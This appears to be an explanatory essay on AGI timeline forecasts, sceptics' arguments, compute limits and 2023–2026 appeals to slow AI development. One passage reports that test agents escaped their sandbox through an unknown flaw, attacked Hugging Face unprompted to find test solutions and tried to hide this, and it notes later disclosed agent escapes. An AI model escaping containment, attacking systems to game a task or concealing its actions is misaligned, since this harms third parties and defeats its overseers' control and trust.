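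The rise between the two grades isn't clear evidence of acceleration, because the group dropped some older predictions from the August comparison. Individual predictions also missed by a lot in both directions, which the average doesn't show. The scenario's leading company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion, by Todd's count. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in the scenario. The group's worst prediction was about how much the public would care about AI.

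Progress can be slower than in *AI 2027* and still beat its authors' median forecasts, because the scenario was faster than those medians. At 75% of the scenario's pace, human-level AI would come in early 2028 instead of mid-2027, which is close to Kokotajlo's original median for AGI and years before Lifland's. The grade is therefore poor evidence that short timelines have failed, though the authors assigned it themselves and the hardest part of the scenario is still to come.

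Company leaders were even bolder, predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The average LEAP expert gave only a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would closely resemble the panel's "rapid" scenario, which matches some of the leaders' claims. Most of the leaders' deadlines haven't passed, so the fairest way to judge them is by their short-range predictions.

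Some of those predictions came true late, if at all. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that fourteen months later, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and few employers had a stronger incentive to use it. Claims about the present can also be exaggerated. According to Observer, the head of Claude Code said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, which is hard to reconcile with the company's later figure.

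Around the same time, Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. That window runs until January 2027.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code fits this reasonably well. Extending the rule to AGI would be a mistake, because a year's delay on the next product is weak evidence about a forecast that also depends on undiscovered methods. But for 2025 and 2026, believing company leaders and adding a year would have produced smaller errors than ignoring them altogether.

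### From test scores to transformation

People who underestimated AI's test scores should now expect higher scores sooner. Whether they should also expect transformative AI sooner depends on how test scores relate to it. The AI Digest survey gives a reason for doubt, because participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to AI's usefulness, rather than because they expect slow benchmark progress.

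The AI researcher Jacob Hilton gives one version of that view in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*. He finds it plausible that AI will be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while still doing most white-collar jobs worse than people do, with world economic growth staying below 10% a year. He sets aside the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which is the main reason others expect success in mathematics and programming to spread.

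This disagreement changes the ratio in Bayes' rule. The forecaster who went from 30% to 56% thought a high score had only a 30% chance under long timelines. If she shared Hilton's view, she might put that chance at 80%, since she would expect excellent scores long before AI transformed the economy. If she kept the chance under short timelines at 90%, the same result would then raise her estimate from 30% to only about 33%.

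Similarly, Cotra doesn't raise her probability of an extreme milestone just because AI reached earlier ones ahead of schedule. She chose those earlier tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Similarly, the correct forecasts about GDP and employment don't necessarily support long timelines. Todd had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and still expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. If both camps expected little economic change by 2026, its absence doesn't favor either. Revenue is better evidence because customers pay for usefulness rather than test scores, and it grew faster than even most optimists expected. But $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of the world economy, and revenue could reach several times that without AI transforming the economy.

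## Why do some experts still expect a slower arrival?

Many people who know this record still expect AGI to arrive later than the AI Futures Project does, though not always by much. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI later. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but that he sees about a 20% chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. 80,000 Hours notes that even many sceptics now accept that AGI could arrive within 20 years.

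### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models are the wrong starting point for human-level AI. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a company, AMI, to build an alternative. He therefore has a financial interest in the question, as do the companies he criticises.

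Language models learn mostly from text, which LeCun thinks contains too little about how the physical world behaves. His alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen next from the present situation and a possible action. He says such a model can be used for planning (Brown University, 2026). A system could try out many actions in the model and choose the one with the best predicted result.

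He supports this with a calculation, reported by the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức. A large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 115 terabytes. The comparison shows that text isn't the only large source of data, but it overstates the child's advantage. Most of the visual data adds nothing new because each moment looks nearly the same as the one before, whereas text is already a condensed form of what people know. Developers can also train models on video.

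Several of LeCun's more specific claims have not held up well. In a 2025 podcast, he said that a language model has a gigantic memory but does not invent new solutions, as Xataka reports in *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. The formally checked proofs that AI agents produced in 2026 count against this, because the agents could not have retrieved answers that nobody had found before.

In Shaastra's interview *The future of AI is not LLMs*, Yann LeCun objected that a language model does a fixed amount of computation on its input. That is roughly true of each token, but a reasoning model can do more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens. The Digital Speaker's *The AI Revolution Is Already Obsolete, Says Yann LeCun* lists four flaws he saw in language models: no understanding of the physical world, no memory, no reasoning and no ability to plan. Reasoning models and agents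 have made substantial progress on reasoning and planning, at least on tasks where a program can check the result.

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those they were trained on, and that AI also needs explicit symbolic rules. His dismissal of Schmidt's forecast about mathematics now looks too confident, whether or not the Navier–Stokes proof turns out to be correct. But he could fairly point out that the most trustworthy new proofs are the ones a rule-based program verified.

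LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. In July 2026 he said that language models were "completely useless, essentially" on video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He said this is why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. Both gaps would matter for high-level machine intelligence, which covers physical work, but much less for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can work through a computer. Someone could agree with LeCun about robots and still expect AI research to be automated in 2027.

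LeCun himself rejects that combination. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). While still at Meta, he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use them as the foundation of AI. That deadline falls in 2030 at the latest, and the leading systems of 2026 are still built on language models.

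A robot that does housework in homes it has never seen, controlled by a descendant of today's language models, would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. Erdil predicts that part of this will happen by 2027, with AI able to control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. However, Fortune (2025) quotes LeCun as claiming only that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs." Developers have already added reinforcement learning and tools, so he could credit a success to those additions rather than to scaling.

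### Learning on the job

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone saves it as text, because its parameters normally stay fixed after training. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to amnesia because the model has one memory in its parameters and another in its current session, and nothing connects them. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

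Patel (2025) thinks companies get so little human-like work out of AI mainly because models don't learn on the job. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick clips for his podcast, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and improved. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student. A beginner couldn't play well at the first attempt from notes alone, however long they were.

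In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He thought that if progress stopped with that summer's models, they would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs.

An *AI 2027* co-author replied in the comments that he had almost the same date for the taxes but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028. He thought AI would by then be speeding up AI research, so an advance that seemed due in 2032 would come years sooner. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called this implausible because an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would have to discover the method people have sought since the field began.

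He also argued that the companies' spending suggests they don't expect to have an AI soon that can pick up skills by itself. They pay for training exercises that teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if they did. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that expects a much better learner in three years still needs to win customers in the meantime.

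Ryan Greenblatt disputes the premise. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, which is roughly the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Later training runs use thousands of times more. If models could learn as much as people do from the same compute, the available chips would already be enough for AI far beyond human level. Greenblatt expects developers to automate AI research before they build models that learn this efficiently.

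METR found that its own staff, who knew the code, were many times faster than outside contractors, which supports Patel. He adds that much of this context is too local to train for in advance. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that image classification was easy to train. Patel argues that a laboratory can't build a new training pipeline, tailored to how it prepares its slides, for each of the hundred small judgements its staff make in a day.

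However, models without continual learning have gone much further in software than many people expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some programming tasks that would take people years or decades. It puts the task length for 90% success much lower, at more like hours or days. The prediction is for tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check, and an agent can evidently build up enough context for them within one long session. It does not cover the judgement calls in Patel's example.

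Anthropic's researchers have been more optimistic about solving continual learning directly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that it may be "not as difficult as it seems", while his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But in August 2026, Patel wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that models were still passing written notes from one session to the next.

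Patel has hardly changed his view. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, a range that includes his original date of 2032. His August 2026 essay repeats the saxophone argument without giving a new date. He has always also expected dramatic change later, because copies of an AI that learns on the job could pool what they learn. His original date is also earlier than the median forecasts of most of the surveys and panels.

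Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has changed his tone much more. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had watched people make predictions for about 15 years, that the remaining problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". He did not derive the number from a model. He had a high standard in mind, an agent that someone would hire in place of an employee or intern, as Willison (2025) notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

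In the same interview, Karpathy called the output of coding agents "slop" and said he mostly preferred autocomplete. Ten weeks later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to use the new tools properly. Alberto (2026) quotes both statements in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* and attributes the change to better coding agents, especially Claude Code. In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to work on using Claude to speed up pretraining research.

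By October 2026 he was writing that AI could finish in weeks what had taken some of the industry's most experienced people years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years of work in weeks*. He gave no new date for AGI, and he now works for a company that benefits from such claims. But he withdrew much of what he had said about agents within three months of saying it, which matters to anyone who still quotes his "a decade away" forecast. He has not said that an agent can replace an employee, which was his original test.

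If a company replaced experienced staff with a model whose parameters never change, and the work stayed as good, that would be stronger evidence against this argument than progress on continual learning. It would show that the job can be done without continual learning.

### From invention to use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor allow for rapid progress in AI and still expect its effects on the economy to take decades. They separate four things that forecasts often run together:

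- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns a method into a product that people can use.
- Adoption is a decision by a person, team or company to use the product.
- Diffusion is the wider process through which use spreads, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

A Jotwell review of their work gives an example from law. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

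An AI ability can arrive years before the transformation it makes possible. Suppose a model can do legal research without help in 2028, a reliable product follows in 2031, and half of all law firms have reorganised around it by 2043. If the model arrives two years earlier and the later steps take as long as before, the transformation comes in 2041. In that case, evidence that AI research has sped up should shorten a forecaster's expected wait for the ability by a large proportion, but the expected wait for the transformation by only a small one.

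These experts' main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, changed how they hired and trained workers, and gave workers more autonomy. They had to work this out by experiment, one industry at a time.

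The need for safety slows progress further where mistakes can cause serious harm. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars improve through a loop of driving, collecting data and retraining, much as the program AlphaZero improved at chess by playing itself. That process took hours for AlphaZero but has taken more than two decades for cars, because developers can't let them crash millions of times as they learn.

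Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. They report substantial job losses in a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, and say trials with professionals usually find a modest benefit from working with AI. This evidence predates reasoning models and useful agents, so it is a better guide to how slowly adoption begins than to its current level.

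The gap between models' abilities and their use has persisted. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI found better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions older models already answered well enough. In October 2026, Karpathy guessed that about 20 million of the world's eight billion people used the best models professionally for programming and mathematics, and that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit.

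Patel thinks the reason companies aren't using AI more is that it can't yet do the work, and that slow diffusion is an excuse. He argues that skilled immigrants join an economy almost immediately, an example he borrows from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, and that a real AGI would do so even more easily. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy an AI worker it had already tested instead of taking a risk on a new one.

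The history of speech recognition provides some support for this. In an interview by James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that practically every speech recogniser on mobile phones used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing an improvement. But phone makers only had to replace one component and their customers did not have to change anything, whereas factory owners had to rebuild.

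Which of these cases AI will resemble depends on whether companies have to adapt to AI or AI can adapt to them through continual learning. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict, as Patel does, that today's AI will spread slowly. But if developers solve continual learning, Patel expects AI's value to jump suddenly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and law firms to keep reorganising at their usual pace.

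Revenue has so far grown faster than Patel expected. In December 2025 he thought AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached a yearly rate of $100 billion in July 2026, and one doubling would bring them to his figure. But knowledge workers earn tens of trillions a year, hundreds of times more than the two companies' combined revenue.

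In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. AI research is the most likely exception, because an AI company can use its own models as soon as they are ready, without waiting for customers or regulators. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect the economy to transform years after AGI, but not to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive late.

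The argument that AI adoption will be slow would be much weaker if a cautious, heavily regulated field such as medicine began using AI for most of its routine work within two or three years of a model being able to do it.

### Compute, power and money

The compute used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Patel argues that this can't continue past 2030 because companies would run short of chips and power, and eventually of money. Todd reports that the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so quadrupling compute each year multiplies the cost by 2.8 (4 × 0.7). If the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2026 (an invented figure), it would cost about $60 billion in 2030, $1.3 trillion in 2033 and over $10 trillion in 2035, or about a tenth of the world economy.

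Training text could also run out. Xataka cites an Epoch AI estimate that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which developers could exhaust between 2026 and 2032. That is about ten times the 30 trillion tokens used to train a typical large model. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model trained on ten times as much text should also be ten times larger, so training it takes 100 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that point in a little over three years. Companies can repeat text, generate more or rely on reinforcement learning, which needs problems instead of text. But Patel points out that reinforcement learning has no well-established public trend like the one for pretraining. He quotes Ord's estimate that a gain comparable to a new GPT generation would require about a million times more reinforcement learning, which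 would take ten years at fourfold growth a year.

When compute growth slows, progress has to come mostly from better algorithms. A simple calculation shows how this affects forecast arrival dates. It assumes that compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. At the start of 2031, compute growth drops to 1.5-fold. In the last column, algorithmic progress also drops to 1.5-fold, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

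| Date of a milestone if nothing slows | If only compute slows | If algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2033 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 2036 | 2039 | 2046 |

The slowdown doesn't affect a forecast of 2029 but can add a decade to a forecast of 2036. Patel draws the same conclusion when he writes that AGI comes "this decade or bust", meaning that the chance per year falls sharply after 2030. This argument therefore gives little reason to dismiss short timelines. It makes arrival in the early 2030s less likely, which leaves a larger share of the probability before then or long after. In spring 2026 Todd estimated that existing trends would produce something like AGI in three to four years even without an acceleration, so the trends would need to continue for almost exactly as long as there is money to fund them.

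By then, there were signs that compute was scarce. Todd reports that the price of renting chips had risen 30% in four months instead of falling. Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter, and he thought a lack of compute would prevent that growth from continuing. Both figures are consistent with a compute shortage, but also with AI becoming much more useful, and high prices encourage companies to build more data centres. METR saw no sign of such a limit at Anthropic for the following 12 months.

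Scarce compute could delay a transformation even after the technology exists. Todd estimates that all the world's AI chips could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities, which is only a few percent of the global workforce. One leading chip rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten of these AI workers. If they became as good as people, companies would bid up the price, which Todd thinks could approach a typical American office wage of $50 an hour. Employers would then use AI first where it was worth the most, perhaps in AI research, and other work would have to wait for more chips.

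The argument would fail if training compute were still growing fourfold a year in 2032, or if that growth slowed but models kept improving at the same rate. The forecasters with the shortest timelines expect AGI before anyone could observe either outcome.

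## How were shorter timelines used to argue for urgency?

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and campaigners have cited short timelines to argue that someone must act before anyone can check the forecasts, but they have disagreed about what to do.

### From GPT-4 to *AI 2027*

The best-known early appeal came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In support, it claimed that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper that described "sparks" of AGI in the model. It gave no date for AGI. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that most AI research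 and the use of existing products could continue.

About 32,000 people have signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, and no leading laboratory paused.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a good reply to the letter's hope for better safety research, but a weaker one to the signatories' other aims, such as regulators, auditors and liability rules, which take time to set up however capable the current models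 are.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no evidence or date and called for no specific action, which made it easy to sign. It helped make extinction from AI a respectable subject for governments.

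Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave both a date and a plan in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. He added the gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer.

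In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner judged GPT-2 to be about as able as a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, about as able as a smart high-school student. His best guess was that effective compute would grow another 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. A second jump in ability of the same size would then produce something like an expert, able to do the work of an AI researcher. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that millions of copies could then do a decade's worth of research on algorithms in a year.

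The counting is easy to check, but school ages aren't a unit of measurement, so the calculation doesn't show that the gap between a student and a researcher is the same size as the gap between a preschooler and a student. Cotra had a similar problem when she chose an anchor for her forecasts, and forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizons have it when they choose a target.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets far better, and he expected the government to take charge of an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That November, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It is unclear how much the essay influenced the recommendation. Aschenbrenner also started an investment firm based on his view of AI, so he stood to profit if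 investors came to share it.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave similar dates but treated China's determination to compete as part of the danger. In one of its two endings, the leading American company keeps racing and loses control of its AI, which kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down to use models it can monitor more easily. The authors warned that they did not recommend even the second ending as a plan. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When asked about pausing AI development, he worried that China might not pause too.

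### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's explanation that the company was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and reach the internet. They concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and attacked it without being told to. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, investigators found that nearly 700 agents had taken part and had tried to hide what they did.

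Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They gave no date. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. More than 1,200 people eventually signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

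Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the lab employees were asking for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, so people could sign the letter without agreeing that it was time to slow down. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google even thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one after a crisis. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI replied that the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future".

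Amodei went further in September. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had also persuaded him. His deadline concerned a particular danger, not AGI. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

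- Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk expected research to continue as before while companies withheld new abilities from the public. His version would do little about Amodei's main concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

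The next appeals followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues, who now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. They wanted the whole industry to stop and governments to follow with an international agreement. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence it had removed from METR's report.

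In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave a more detailed plan. He still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but he wants laws to limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. A company would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has begun with a wait of 14 days and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

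The longer the wait, the more such a rule would slow progress. Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days, and all research stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would make each cycle 12% longer, reducing a twofold acceleration to about 1.8 times. A 90-day wait would make each cycle 75% longer, reducing it to about 1.1 times. Both calculations exaggerate the effect, since staff could keep working with the previous model. Anthropic's present rule therefore serves more to test the procedure than to slow progress much.

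Amodei would also let a government agency block the training of a model that lacked adequate safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, considers this the most far-reaching part of the plan, because it comes close to requiring a licence to train. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day, proposing shared limits on how capable AI may become. The limits would rise only as companies proved their safeguards, but Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce them.

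### Opposite demands from similar dates

| Appeal | Date or period given | What its authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None | A pause of at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Priority for the risk |
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | AGI plausible by 2027 | An American project that beats China |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None, though automated research "could be close" | Tools for a later slowdown |
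| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | A very damaging swarm possible in 6 to 12 months | Evaluators and agreed limits |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | An industry-wide pause, then a treaty |

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both pointed to 2027, and both feared that China would steal American work. Aschenbrenner saw this as a reason to secure the labs and build faster. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project saw it as another reason not to train a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, because China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

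They disagree mostly about which danger is greater and which one can be reduced. Hurrying makes sense if a company can control a superintelligent AI, because building one second could be disastrous, but building one first offers no protection if nobody can control it yet. A short timeline raises the stakes in both cases, so it can't settle the disagreement. Evidence about whether companies can control their models, or whether the United States could verify a deal with China, would do more to settle it than a better forecast.

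Amodei tries to satisfy both sides by proposing to slow American companies down while keeping advanced chips from China. He argues that the resulting lead gives the United States time to be careful. The plan works only if the lead is longer than the delay, and it gives China little reason to cooperate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

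### Does the argument work?

Most of these appeals depend on the same reasoning. Very dangerous AI may arrive soon, governments and other institutions act slowly, and mistakes with such AI could be enormous and irreversible. Institutions should therefore start acting now, before they know when such AI will arrive.

The conclusion doesn't require anyone to think AI will *probably* arrive soon. A precaution is worth taking if:

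chance of the harm × share of the harm the precaution prevents × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

Take an attack that would do $300 billion in damage, in line with Amodei's warning, and a precaution that would prevent a fifth of it. If the attack has a 5% chance of happening, the precaution is worth up to $3 billion. If the chance is 50%, it is worth up to $30 billion. Two people who hold these views should both support a system of evaluators that costs $1 billion, but only the second should support a slowdown that costs $20 billion. (All the figures except the rough size of the damage are invented.)

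The case for urgency therefore depends mostly on the chance of harm before a precaution started today would be ready, not on whether the median date for AGI is 2030 or 2045. Someone with a late median can still think that chance is substantial. Ege Erdil's median is 2040, but he gives a 20% chance to AI beyond any human expert before 2029. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate, that is a good reason to begin negotiating now.

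The same formula also shows the argument's weaknesses. If the harm is extinction, it is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify any sacrifice, and the formula no longer helps to separate careful warnings from far-fetched ones. The share of harm prevented is also a guess, and it can be negative. Trump's supporters think an American slowdown would let China win. If so, a higher chance of powerful AI soon makes slowing down look worse.

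Governments can evidently act quickly when a measure needs only one signature, although Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Seven months after the pause letter, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to report their largest training runs. But such measures don't last, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. Laws and treaties last longer but take longer to make, so short timelines are a stronger reason to start early on them than on executive orders.

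Some precautions make sense on any timeline. Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher at Meta who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. A hospital or bank that such an agent can break into this year needs better security whether transformative AI comes in 2028 or 2060. There is also a good case for mandatory incident reports. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further escapes by agents, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

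The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, as Amodei concedes. His prediction of a far larger attack assumes that agents will become more capable without becoming better behaved, and the incident can't establish that. But his prediction is easier to test than a forecast of AGI, because it concerns existing kinds of system and covers several months. Incidents like this one support tighter security and outside testing much more directly than a ban on superintelligence.

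### False alarms, interests and hasty rules

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accepts that losing control of AI and losing jobs to it are legitimate worries, but thinks Anthropic exaggerates them well beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes him accusing the company of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company gets rules written to suit itself. New rules require lawyers and tests, which an established company can afford more easily than a start-up can.

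Anthropic's timing gives some support to the suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company went public in November, and saying that its product may transform the world could help it sell shares. But a law that let an agency block Anthropic's next model would be a risk to its investors, and Amodei opposes letting a federal law override most state laws that are stricter or weaken companies' liability.

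People who stand to gain from faster AI development deserve the same scrutiny. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train faster, and its head, Jensen Huang, arranged a call in which Trump attacked the warnings. Motives are a reason to discount anyone's unsupported claims, but not to dismiss the break-in at Hugging Face.

False alarms also do harm. People may ignore a later warning if earlier ones seem to have been wrong, and delaying AI delays its benefits. If AI leads to earlier cures, a year's delay also means more deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

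However, a warning isn't necessarily wrong because a year passes without the event it described. An event with a 10% chance of happening should fail to happen nine times out of ten. Most of the appeals gave neither a probability nor a deadline, so neither critics nor supporters can use the outcome to settle whether they were right. Amodei's warning was better because it gave a timeframe of six to 12 months, but it said only that the attack "could" happen, which still allows for no attack.

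Haste can also produce bad rules. Sacks compares Amodei's proposed regulator to the office that issues Americans' driving licences, and predicts that it would delay models while China moved ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that confining powerful AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and leave society more vulnerable if one of them failed. These objections are strong against a permanent licensing system designed in a few weeks, but weaker against evaluators and incident reports, which would also give later lawmakers better information. The concern about haste also applies to a rushed national project to beat China.

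Others think the proposed measures are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's idea of good safety practice remains inadequate and that the company speeds up the race it wants to restrain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Over 134,000 people have signed a separate 2025 Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

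### How governments responded

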